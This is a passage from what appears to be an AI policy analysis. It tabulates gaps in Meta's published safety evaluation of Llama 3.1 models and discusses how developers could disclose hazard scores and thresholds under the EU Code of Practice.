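| The exact model tested, and whether its refusals were on | Llama 3.1 70B and 405B; nothing on refusals |
| The result and the threshold | No significant uplift; no scores or threshold |
| Scores for both models on the same hazard test | None from Meta; FAR.AI later reported 66% for the 3B and 85% for the 405B on biology questions |
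| Differences between the models | Pruning, distillation and up to 9 trillion tokens of further training; no discussion of their effect on risk |
| Whether the testers simulated an attacker's fine-tuning | No such test reported |
| What would make the claim out of date | Nothing |

The missing hazard scores would be the easiest to add. The threshold is harder to disclose, because companies may fear that attackers could learn from an exact figure which abilities matter, or that it would lead to disputes over a single number. A developer could still publish the margin and let an independent body check the rest.

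Signatories of the Code already have to prepare much of this information for any model above the EU threshold. Their reports to the AI Office cover test results, elicitation methods and the conditions under which the case for release would no longer hold. For a smaller model released alongside one above the threshold, the main extra work would be running the automated tests and publishing the comparison.
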